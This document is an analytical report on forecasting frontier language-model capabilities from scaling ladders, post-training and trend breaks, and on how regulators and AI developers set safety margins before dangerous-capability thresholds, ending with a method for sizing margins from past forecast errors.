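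If about 90% of the ranges contained the actual point at 100 times the ladder's compute, and most spanned a factor of ten or less, developers would have good reason to try the method on larger runs. If the ranges had to span several powers of ten to reach that coverage, developers could tell little from a flat score on the small runs about whether the next model will have the ability.

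## Does the forecast cover the model that is released?

The forecasts described so far mostly concern base models, which have had only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Safety rules usually concern the model people use. Before release, the developer trains the base model further, often with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for good answers. The developer also gives it tools and better instructions, and users may improve it again after release. The developer may also have changed the pretraining recipe since training the ladder. Any of these changes can move the score outside an interval that was right for the base model.

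### Gains after pretraining

Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from RL. A forecast based on loss alone would have given them roughly the same score.

Mowshowitz (2026) sees this pattern over a longer period in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training (all training after pretraining) and from the shift to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

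Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how quickly such gains accumulate. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and fitted this formula:

capability = a + b·(base model's loss) + c·(release date)

Capability here is measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the index rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is about half the overall gain of the best open-weight models, which was 13.3 points a year. A forecaster who fitted the relationship between loss and capability to models a year older would therefore predict a score about 7 points too low. The interval is for the average yearly gain, so a single new model could be much further from the trend. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

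### The best score for a given amount of compute

A forecaster can include these gains by predicting the scores of finished models from the compute used to train their base models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, many of them versions of the same base model. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a capability boundary, a curve that about 98% of models with a given amount of compute should score below.

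To fit it, they used a smoothed version of the quantile penalty described earlier, often called the pinball loss. If u is a model's score minus the boundary, the penalty is:

(1/κ)·log(1 + e^(κu)) + (τ − 1)·u

Here τ is 0.98, the share of models that should be below the boundary, and κ is 50. With these values, a model well above the boundary adds about 49 times as much to the fitting loss as one equally far below, so only about 2% of models end up above the fitted boundary. The boundary is an S-curve in log compute that can't fall as compute rises.

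An upper quantile suits a safety question better than an average because the rule is about what someone could get out of the base model. Suppose that post-trained versions of one base model have normally distributed scores with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 7% of versions would exceed a threshold of 55%, even though it is 15 points above the mean. If 50 teams each released an independent version, at least one would exceed the threshold 97% of the time. The 98th percentile, 60.5%, is a much better guide than the mean to how high a version could score, though at least one of the 50 versions would still exceed it 64% of the time.

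Zhang and colleagues tested whether boundaries stay valid as methods improve. They divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted each boundary to one period, and checked it against the next.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Estimated boundary at 10²⁴ FLOP | In later periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 82.8% | Too low in the earliest test |
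| BBH | A mixture of hard tasks | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH Level 5 | Difficult competition math | 53.9% | Kept rising |
| MuSR | Reasoning about narratives | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 42.4% | Stable |

"Stable" means that the share of later models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of 98%. This is a loose standard, because it allows 4% of models to exceed the boundary, twice as many as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the average coverage error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute.

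The team then tested about 2,400 more open-weight models, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries were still above nearly all the best scores, except in math, where the boundary rose mainly for models with the most compute. In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the whole period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Training a model of that size on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so the table's 53.9% for math was probably far too low for new models by the end of the period.

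Base models also scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A ladder's forecast for a base model therefore predicts the released model's scores reasonably well on tests of knowledge but poorly on tests of reasoning. Many dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, probably depend more on reasoning than MMLU-Pro does.

Zhang and colleagues checked only later models whose compute was within the range of the earlier ones, so these tests measured change over time and not extrapolation. A developer's largest model yet would be outside that range. The models were also mainly open-weight, but the team fit a boundary to closed models with known compute on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and found that a simple S-curve matched a more flexible one. That supports the shape of the curve but doesn't test it on later releases.

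The boundary also depends on who made the models in the sample. A public leaderboard includes many models by small teams, and a leading developer with better methods could routinely exceed the 98th percentile of those models' scores. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the true boundary would be higher than their estimate if an underrepresented group of models consistently did better.

### Forecasting agents by date

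Agents are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Their scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software around the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold on the software problems of SWE-bench Verified. It solved about 33%, while the same model with the best public scaffold solved 62.2%. Better elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, thus raised the score by about 29 points without further training.

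The team compared six ways of forecasting the best models' scores. Two predicted the score directly, from training compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either Elo or PC-1. Elo is a rating based on people's choices between two models' answers, and PC-1 is a single number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks.

To backtest the methods, the team sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and forecast the next one. The table shows the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

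| Input | Direct | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Release date gave better forecasts than compute in both two-step methods, probably because later models benefit from better algorithms as well as more compute. The comparison is noisy because it includes only models that set a new record in their group.

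For agents, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo from release date, then the score from Elo, because Elo was public for almost all the leading models. They forecast that by early 2026 agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best elicitation. Elsewhere in the paper, these figures are 55% and 85%.

The research organization Epoch AI reported in a review of forecasts that the record was 80.9% at the end of 2025. The high-elicitation forecast was 4 to 6 points too high, well within the 9.5-point error from the backtest. This record can't be used to test the low-elicitation forecast, because that would require running late-2025 models in the original simple scaffold.

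The low forecast can still be adjusted for elicitation. Elicitation raised the score from 33% to 62.2%, a gain of 1.21 logits. Adding the same gain to the 54% forecast gives about 80%, very close to the record. Some of that accuracy was luck, because one model's elicitation gain is weak evidence for the next model's. But working in logits is sensible, because adding 29 percentage points to a forecast of 85% would give 114%.

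The team let its S-curve rise to 100%, which may explain part of the overestimate. Epoch AI found that the models it had run solved only 87% of the problems between them. It doubts that flawed problems explain why scores stopped near 80%, and estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems have errors. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 16% of the benchmark, so flaws may matter more than Epoch AI thought.

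Epoch AI wrote mainly about an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025. The table shows their median forecasts.

| Benchmark | Score at the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result | Forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard math) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
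| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 |

The baselines for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath were soon out of date. OpenAI's o3 raised them to 71.7% and 24%.

The largest error was in cybersecurity, where the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. Epoch AI thinks that many respondents didn't extrapolate the existing trend on Cybench and expected developers to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking. The median respondent also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did, but one such event is weak evidence of bad calibration. The Cybench error shows why the width of an interval for cyberattacks shouldn't be based on a method's accuracy on software problems.

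### The break in OpenAI's loss trend

Pimpale and colleagues' method assumes that ability keeps rising at the same rate over time. Such an assumption can fail badly, as OpenAI's pretraining losses show. In November 2026, Pachocki released the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of the evaluation group METR, fitted two joined lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

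Suppose a forecaster had extended the earlier line from February to November 2026. They would have expected loss to fall by 0.017 nats, whereas the new line gives a fall of 0.117, an error of 0.10 nats. On an S-curve with a moderate slope of k = 5, a task forecast to score 50% would have scored 62%, and with k = 20 it would have scored 88%. The forecaster could not have anticipated this from earlier errors, because they all came from years in which loss fell slowly.

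The size of the break is uncertain, partly because the new slope is based on only a few of the 13 models. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had little held-out code to measure on, and that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have affected the comparison. He also mentions, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Newer models may also predict code better because they train on more of it, without being better in general. In Ivanov's open-weight models, loss on code was strongly correlated with loss on web text and other material, which makes this explanation less likely.

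Even if the break is real, its cause matters for the next forecast. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Once it solved those problems, two years of ordinary research results arrived together, and the company could quickly use computing capacity that had built up. If so, progress should slow again when the backlog runs out, and extending the new trend will overestimate improvement. If research itself has become faster, the new rate could continue or increase. The old and new rates differ by 0.134 nats over a year, and a prediction interval for a forecast by date should cover both.

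### What the break means for a ladder

A ladder relates loss to compute, not date, so the break's implications for its forecast depend on what caused the break. OpenAI's chart has only dates on the horizontal axis, and Raschka says he would still like to see it with training compute there instead. Without that version, outsiders can't tell how much of the faster fall came from larger runs and how much from better recipes.

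| Cause of the faster progress | Ladder trained with the old recipe | Ladder trained with the new recipe |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Still valid, but it may have to extrapolate further | Valid, with the same caution |
| A better pretraining recipe | Forecasts too high a loss | Valid if the gain follows the fitted curve to larger sizes |
| Better RL or scaffolds | Loss forecast valid; score of the released model too low | Loss forecast valid; score of the released model too low |

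Training recipes have changed a great deal. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, a 2025 recipe needed about 1/44 of the compute of a 2019 recipe for the same benchmark results, and a 2019 curve of score against compute would overestimate the compute needed in 2025 by a factor of about 44.

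The old relationship between loss and score may also no longer hold when the training data improves, as with the models trained on C4 and RedPajama. For a related reason, Patel and Han compared benchmark scores instead of loss. Loss on one fixed text wouldn't be a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

A developer might try to keep using an old ladder by measuring the new recipe's advantage in a few small runs and applying it as a fixed correction. This correction can be too small because some improvements grow with scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which ordinary models need 1.1 times as much compute to match mixture-of-experts models at 10²⁰ FLOP, but 4 times as much at 10²⁵. Applying the 1.1 correction to the larger run would underestimate its effective compute by a factor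 of 3.6. If the score rises by 0.6 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier five-run example, a forecast of 50% should have been 58%. With a steeper slope of 2 logits, it should have been 75%.

Training a whole new ladder avoids the fixed correction. But if the new recipe's advantage appears only at scales above the largest small run, the forecast will still underestimate the new model's performance.

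### Which past errors count

Conformal intervals assume exchangeability, so past errors are informative only for forecasts made in the same way about the same kind of model. Delphi's 0.2% error in predicting loss can't set the width of an interval for a task score after RL. Pimpale and colleagues measured their method's 9.5-point error on leaderboard tests such as MMLU-Pro, but then used the method for agents with tools. Zhang and colleagues measured coverage within a familiar range of compute, so their 2.2-point figure can't serve as the margin for a run ten times larger.

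A developer with no record of forecast errors for released models can build an interval by combining a forecast for the base model with an estimate of later gains. Suppose it forecasts that the base model will score 30%, or −0.85 logits, with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits. In earlier generations, post-training and better elicitation together added 1.2 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The forecast for the released model is then 0.35 logits. If the two errors are independent, its standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.5²) = 0.58 logits.

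| Model | Forecast | Approximate 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 19% to 44% |
| Released model | 59% | 31% to 82% |

A threshold of 50% is safely above the base model's interval, but the released model would more likely than not exceed it. The released model's interval is also much wider, and most of its width comes from uncertainty about the later stages, which a longer ladder wouldn't reduce.

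Even this interval is too narrow if the developer has seen only a few generations. With five past gains, the textbook formula for predicting the sixth gives a range of about 3 standard deviations either way instead of 2. The formula also assumes that the next gain will resemble the earlier ones. A company's first reasoning model would have broken that assumption, since no earlier generation had gone through large-scale RL.

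### Detecting a break early

Detecting a change in the pretraining recipe takes the least compute before the target run, when the developer can train the new recipe at two or more of the old ladder's sizes and compare the results with the old curve. A constant gap suggests a fixed gain in efficiency, while a growing gap suggests the kind of improvement Davidson describes. Each size needs several seeds if the expected gain is small, because repeated runs in the collection that Bryant and Liu reanalyzed typically differed by 0.027 nats, more than a year of OpenAI's progress at the old rate.

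Post-training needs its own check because, as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't reflect it. A developer could apply its newest RL methods and scaffold to an older base model and compare the score with that of the version it released. Both versions share the same base model, so the difference measures only the effect of the newer RL and scaffold. This may understate the gain for a stronger base model, which might make better use of the same RL.

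After new models come out, the developer can count how many exceed a boundary fitted to earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues expect this count to reveal a new kind of recipe. If 100 independent models are tested against a 98% boundary, six or more would exceed it by chance only about 1.5% of the time. Versions of one base model aren't independent, so it is better to count base models or developers where possible. The check can be repeated at lower cost by testing only the most informative models. The team recovered almost the same boundaries this way with about 20% of the testing cost, and with 5% on GPQA and MuSR.

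A standard test for a break in a trend over time compares one straight line with two joined lines and penalizes the second fit for its extra parameters. With 13 data points, the Bayesian information criterion, a common form of this penalty, favors two lines only if they reduce the squared error by about a third. That requires data from several AI models after the break, so the test usually confirms a change some months late.

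The result also depends on the measure used. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, but saw no acceleration on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training hasn't focused on such restricted settings. A developer should therefore test for acceleration on the capability its threshold covers.

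It should also look at each company separately. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't do so until late 2025. He suspects that both jumps came from large-scale RL for reasoning. If he is right, an interval that Anthropic calibrated on its own errors before late 2025 would have been too narrow, even though OpenAI's results had already shown how much the new training could add.

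## How safety margins are set today

Developers have to decide how close to a threshold a model can come before they act. Some retest whenever effective compute has grown by a fixed multiple, some let experts judge how large the margin should be, and some test models directly during training and rely little on forecasts. EU rules call for a margin but let the developer choose its size.

### The 10²⁵ FLOP presumption

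The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of society-wide harm. The model's provider must assess and mitigate those risks and make sure the model is safe and secure, according to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. Providers of other general-purpose models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP have only transparency and copyright duties.

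A developer can calculate training compute before the run starts, whereas a benchmark score has to be forecast. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, a model with 100 billion parameters (N) and 17 trillion training tokens (D) takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. Benchmark noise and sharp rises in accuracy don't affect this figure, so the developer needs almost no margin for forecast error.

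The drawback of compute thresholds is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. Patel and Han found that training recipes keep improving, so a fixed threshold corresponds to a more capable model each year.

The compute line may also catch too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, a guide to complying with the Act, assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They want the European Commission to update the line, let providers contest the presumption of systemic risk quickly, and explore thresholds based on capability. A capability threshold would bring back the problem of forecasting what a model can do, which a compute line avoids.

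### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can comply with the EU AI Act without following the Code. The Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most notable company to decline.

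Under Measure 4.1 of the chapter, a developer must define measurable risk tiers, based on model capabilities, for each systemic risk, such as help with cyberattacks. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached. The developer then decides whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must suit the risk and account for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

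| Area of uncertainty | Examples in the Code |
|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capability improvements after the assessment |
| Risk assessments | Under-elicitation in tests; historical accuracy of similar assessments |
| Safeguards | People or models getting around them, switching them off or subverting them |

The Code lists under-elicitation (failing to get a model's best performance in a test) and the accuracy of past assessments as alternative examples, so a developer could argue that allowing for under-elicitation is enough. Measure 4.1 gives no number or formula for the margin and no rule for combining the three areas.

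It's also unclear whether "similar assessments" include forecasts or only tests of finished models. The broader reading seems more natural, because the Code's risk analysis includes gathering forecasts of trends in compute use and algorithmic efficiency. On that reading, a developer that relies on a scaling-law forecast should take into account how far off such forecasts have been.

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 requires the developer to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other developers. The developer must justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

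These measures don't link that estimate to the margin. Measure 4.2 requires a developer to act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, but it doesn't define "soon" or set a probability threshold. Two developers could both estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next tier within six months, and one could start preparing while the other waited.

Developers must also run lighter tests at "trigger points" that they set themselves, based on time, training compute, stage of development or other measures. Before releasing a model in the EU, they report the details of their safety margins to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. Some companies may therefore have given the regulator more precise margins than they have published. Developers must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold.

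### METR's sample framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that a developer could adapt to comply with the Code. METR doesn't consider it state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. Under the November 2025 version, the developer runs lighter tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools. A 100-fold increase in effective compute between a run's first and last tests would include six full doublings. METR left a blank for the developer to justify these trigger points.

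The paragraph on margins closely follows the Code and adds no number. It weakens one point by treating the historical record as only a possible basis for estimating under-elicitation ("perhaps based on historical precedent").

METR specifies that a model reaches the first cyberattack tier if it can solve, with 50% reliability, challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours, and the second tier if it can do the same for 40-hour challenges. A developer could express a margin in the same units, for example by acting when a model can solve four-hour challenges, but METR doesn't suggest one in its paragraph on margins.

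The template also makes some forecasting unavoidable, because a developer must meet some of its requirements before test results are available. Before starting work on a model that will reach the first cyberattack tier, the developer must have security strong enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model. For the second tier, it must also disclose the model's "projected capabilities" to government cybersecurity agencies.

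The August 2025 version had blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of when the developer would exceed its current highest tier. The November version keeps a section on timelines. The August version listed four papers for developers on forecasting dangerous capabilities, including the study by Pimpale and colleagues, but gave no instructions for turning the forecast errors in such studies into a margin.

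A margin can't protect against changes in the threshold. In August, a model reached METR's tier for automated AI research if it could complete machine learning projects that take experts 8 hours. By November, the threshold was 40 hours. A fivefold change in three months could easily exceed any allowance for forecast error.

### A fixed multiple of effective compute

Staff can apply a rule based on effective compute without arguing about each model, and an auditor can check whether they followed it. The rule also limits how far anyone has to extrapolate. A developer that retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute never has to forecast from small runs to a target 100 times larger, where errors are much harder to predict.

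The best-known safety margins are those in Anthropic's early policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. It needed early warning to keep that commitment, so its tests were meant to show a sixfold buffer between a model and the threshold. Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training improvements.

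The two multiples are compatible, since a model that is a factor of six below a threshold should still be a factor of 1.5 below it after a fourfold increase. That is a small margin, because an error of 1 logit shifted the crossing point by a factor of about 3 in the earlier example.

The distance in score also depends heavily on how steeply accuracy rises with compute. For a threshold score of 50%, the table shows the highest score a model can have while still needing a given multiple of its compute to reach the threshold.

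| Buffer in effective compute | 0.6 logits per tenfold increase | 2 logits | 4 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 45% | 35% | 23% |
| 4× | 41% | 23% | 8% |
| 6× | 39% | 17% | 4% |

A sixfold buffer is a margin of about 11 points if the slope is gentle and 46 points if it is steep, in which case the model has to score close to zero. A developer has to know the slope to tell whether a model satisfies the buffer, but it can't measure the slope well while all its models score near zero.

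Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that tests in one domain weren't explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. The company couldn't predict a buffer with confidence using its techniques, so it relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". It considered the risk minimal while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

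Version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to predict confidently the precise buffer required. Staff instead had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold and estimate informally how further scaling would change its performance. Anthropic also extended the post-training interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of improving their tests. The changelog doesn't explain the choice of a factor of four.

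Anthropic has also dropped the fourfold interval. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version contains no compute interval or numerical buffer. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks.

A schedule in months allows more growth between reports when progress speeds up. Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress is effective compute growing 81-fold in a year instead of the normal ninefold. In six months, effective compute would grow threefold at the normal rate, which is within the old fourfold interval, but ninefold at the doubled rate. The extra analyses can fill the gap only if staff notice that a model has become significantly more capable or dangerous.

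The new policy includes one forward-looking test. One way for Anthropic to cross its threshold for automated research is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that plausibly results from AI doing the research. Staff have to compare that rate with both the rate they would expect without significant AI contributions and the fastest sustained rate on record without them. The policy doesn't require them to give an uncertainty range for the comparison.

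### Expert judgment

Experts who set margins by judgment can use evidence that a formula leaves out. They might know that a new scaffold is about to arrive, that a benchmark has flawed questions, or that progress has suddenly accelerated. An expert who knew why OpenAI's loss trend broke could have widened the margin immediately, whereas a margin calculated from older errors would not have accounted for the break.

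Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on this approach. It defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. Below each level, the company sets an "alert threshold", which can combine test results, expert assessments and other information. The alert is meant to come early enough that a model won't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model triggers the alert, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan.

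In the first version of the framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind promised "an adequate safety buffer" to cover the gap between rounds of testing. Setting such a buffer requires forecasting how much a model will improve before the next round. The current risk management process describes the buffer only in words. Staff can test more often or adjust the alert threshold if progress is too fast for the existing buffer.

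The experts can also change the threshold after a model has triggered it, if they judge that risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This is sensible if the original threshold was too cautious, but if the experts are wrong, the margin could shrink just as models approach the critical level. Without published numbers, outsiders can't tell which has happened. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticizes the company's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

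Judgment also gets harder as models approach a threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The company therefore published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The report in effect met part of the requirement that applies once a model crosses the threshold.

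### Testing during training

A developer can avoid much of the forecasting problem by testing the model it is building. The result reflects the actual training recipe, as well as post-training and tools if the test includes them. The developer doesn't have to choose a curve, and even an unexpected jump in ability will show up at the next test.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could open unprecedented new ones. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 6 August, from expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was then developing.

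OpenAI immediately extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, without waiting for proof. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly because of a separate security incident. Its largest planned RL run was on hold while staff trained and tested at smaller scale. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that more testing had led the company to designate Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

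A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out a capability has a safety margin without a numerical buffer. The margin is larger when the developer requires more evidence before ruling the capability out. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the 2025 framework gives too little detail about the level of assurance and hardly discusses the tests, so an outsider can't tell how cautious the rule is.

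The main weakness of direct testing is that it can only find a capability once the model exists. Astra already existed when OpenAI learned that it might have Critical capability, and 25 days passed between the first announcement and the final designation. The company had to move research work to more secure systems while the model was in development, and a significant number of tasks were still paused on 18 August. A good forecast could have let the company prepare those systems earlier.

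A model can also far exceed a threshold between tests. If accuracy rises by 4 logits for each tenfold increase in compute, a model that scores 49% on one test, just below a 50% threshold, could score 76% after its effective compute doubles and 91% after it quadruples. More frequent testing reduces this overshoot, but rushed tests may underestimate what the model can do, as Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests.

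### No margin based on published forecast errors

None of the margins described here is calculated from published forecast errors. The Code mentions the accuracy of past assessments but gives no method for using it. METR's paragraph on margins, Anthropic's current policy, Google DeepMind's risk management process and OpenAI's account of how it slowed work after the Astra results contain no such calculation.

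The companies also don't commit to recording how their predictions of a model's capabilities compare with later results. Anthropic's Risk Reports must review changes in safeguards, certain past decisions to use models internally, and missed safety goals, but they don't have to include this comparison. Without it, nobody can tell whether a sixfold buffer was too small or unnecessarily large, or whether experts usually set their alert thresholds too high.

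The Code could produce some of this evidence. If developers state their timeline estimates as percentiles, the AI Office can later check how often models reached a tier before the 10th-percentile date. It can also compare companies' reported margins with what happened. Each company would produce only a few outcomes, so the office would have to pool results across companies. It would also need staff to do the work. The Code's chairs warn that nobody at the office is currently assigned to track frontier developments, and they recommend a technical foresight unit to do this.

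## Sizing a margin from measured forecast error

A developer can calculate a margin from its past forecast errors. For each past target run, it needs the score it forecast beforehand and the score the model obtained. The margin is how far a new model's score could plausibly exceed its forecast, judging by how far earlier models' scores exceeded theirs.

Checking that the forecast is below the threshold isn't enough. If forecasts are too low as often as they are too high, a model whose forecast score equals the threshold will reach it about half the time, and one whose forecast is just below the threshold will reach it nearly as often. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same problem in factories, where a process that barely meets the required standard has about an even chance of approval.

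### The rule

Let T be the threshold, f the forecast, and e the forecast error, which is the actual score minus the forecast. The model reaches the threshold if f + e is at least T. Suppose the developer knows a number m that the error exceeds with a probability of at most α. It should rely on the forecast only if:

f + m < T

When the forecast is below the threshold by more than the margin m, the model can reach the threshold only if the forecast error is larger than m. The probability of that is at most α, the rate of misses the developer accepts.

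Only under-forecasts matter for this guarantee, because a model that was expected to stay below the threshold still does if it scores lower than forecast. The margin therefore needs only an upper bound on the error, and by the conformal rank formula, 19 past errors are enough for a 95% bound. If past forecasts were nearly all too high, m could be negative, and the rule would then clear some models whose forecast scores are above the threshold. A cautious developer would set m to zero in that case.

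The guarantee limits the miss rate across all forecasts, so the rate among those the rule clears can be higher. Suppose a developer makes 100 forecasts and the rule clears ten. A 5% miss rate allows five misses, and in the worst case all five are among those ten. This could happen if errors are largest when the forecast is low, as they may be on tasks that small models can't do. The developer should therefore also count how often cleared models reach the threshold.

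### Choosing the miss rate from costs

The right value of α depends on the costs of two mistakes. A miss, with cost c_miss, means relying on the forecast when the model crosses the threshold. A false alarm, with cost c_false, means adding safeguards or delaying a run for a model that stays below it. If the probability of crossing is p, the expected costs are:

relying on the forecast: p · c_miss

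treating the threshold as crossed: (1 − p) · c_false

Relying is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

p < c_false / (c_false + c_miss)

If the forecast is exactly m below the threshold, the probability of crossing is α. Setting α equal to the right-hand side therefore gives the two choices the same expected loss at the edge of the margin. For example, α is 1/20, or 5%, if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

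A conformal bound needs at least (1 − α)/α past errors, which equals c_miss/c_false for this α. A developer that considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm therefore needs at least 99 comparable past forecasts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same cost ratio to decide how strong the evidence from adversarial testing must be before a model is deployed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' inner workings, describes a forecasting problem with similarly unequal costs, in which researchers wanted to predict whether a large model would memorize a particular piece of training text. Missing a case meant training a full model that leaks the text, which was worse than discarding a cheap trial run after a false alarm.

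People can disagree about α even if they agree about the forecast. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that some stakeholders will tolerate false positives from a threshold more readily than others. A developer bears most of the loss from a false alarm, but much of the harm from a miss may fall on other people. Suppose a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm in total, but only nine times as much to the developer. If the developer counted only its own losses, it would choose an α of 10% instead of 1%. This is a good reason for a regulator to set α, or at least to review it.

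### A worked example

Suppose a developer has made 19 comparable forecasts, and the largest under-forecast was 0.6 logits. With 19 errors and an α of 5%, the bound is the largest under-forecast, so m = 0.6 logits. The table shows the forecast at which the developer should start treating each threshold as crossed.

| Threshold | Threshold in logits | Minus the margin | Treated as crossed at a forecast of | Margin in points |
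|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.80 | 5.75% | 4.25 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −1.70 | 15.5% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.60 | 35.4% | 14.6 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.50 | 62.2% | 12.8 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 | 83.2% | 6.8 |

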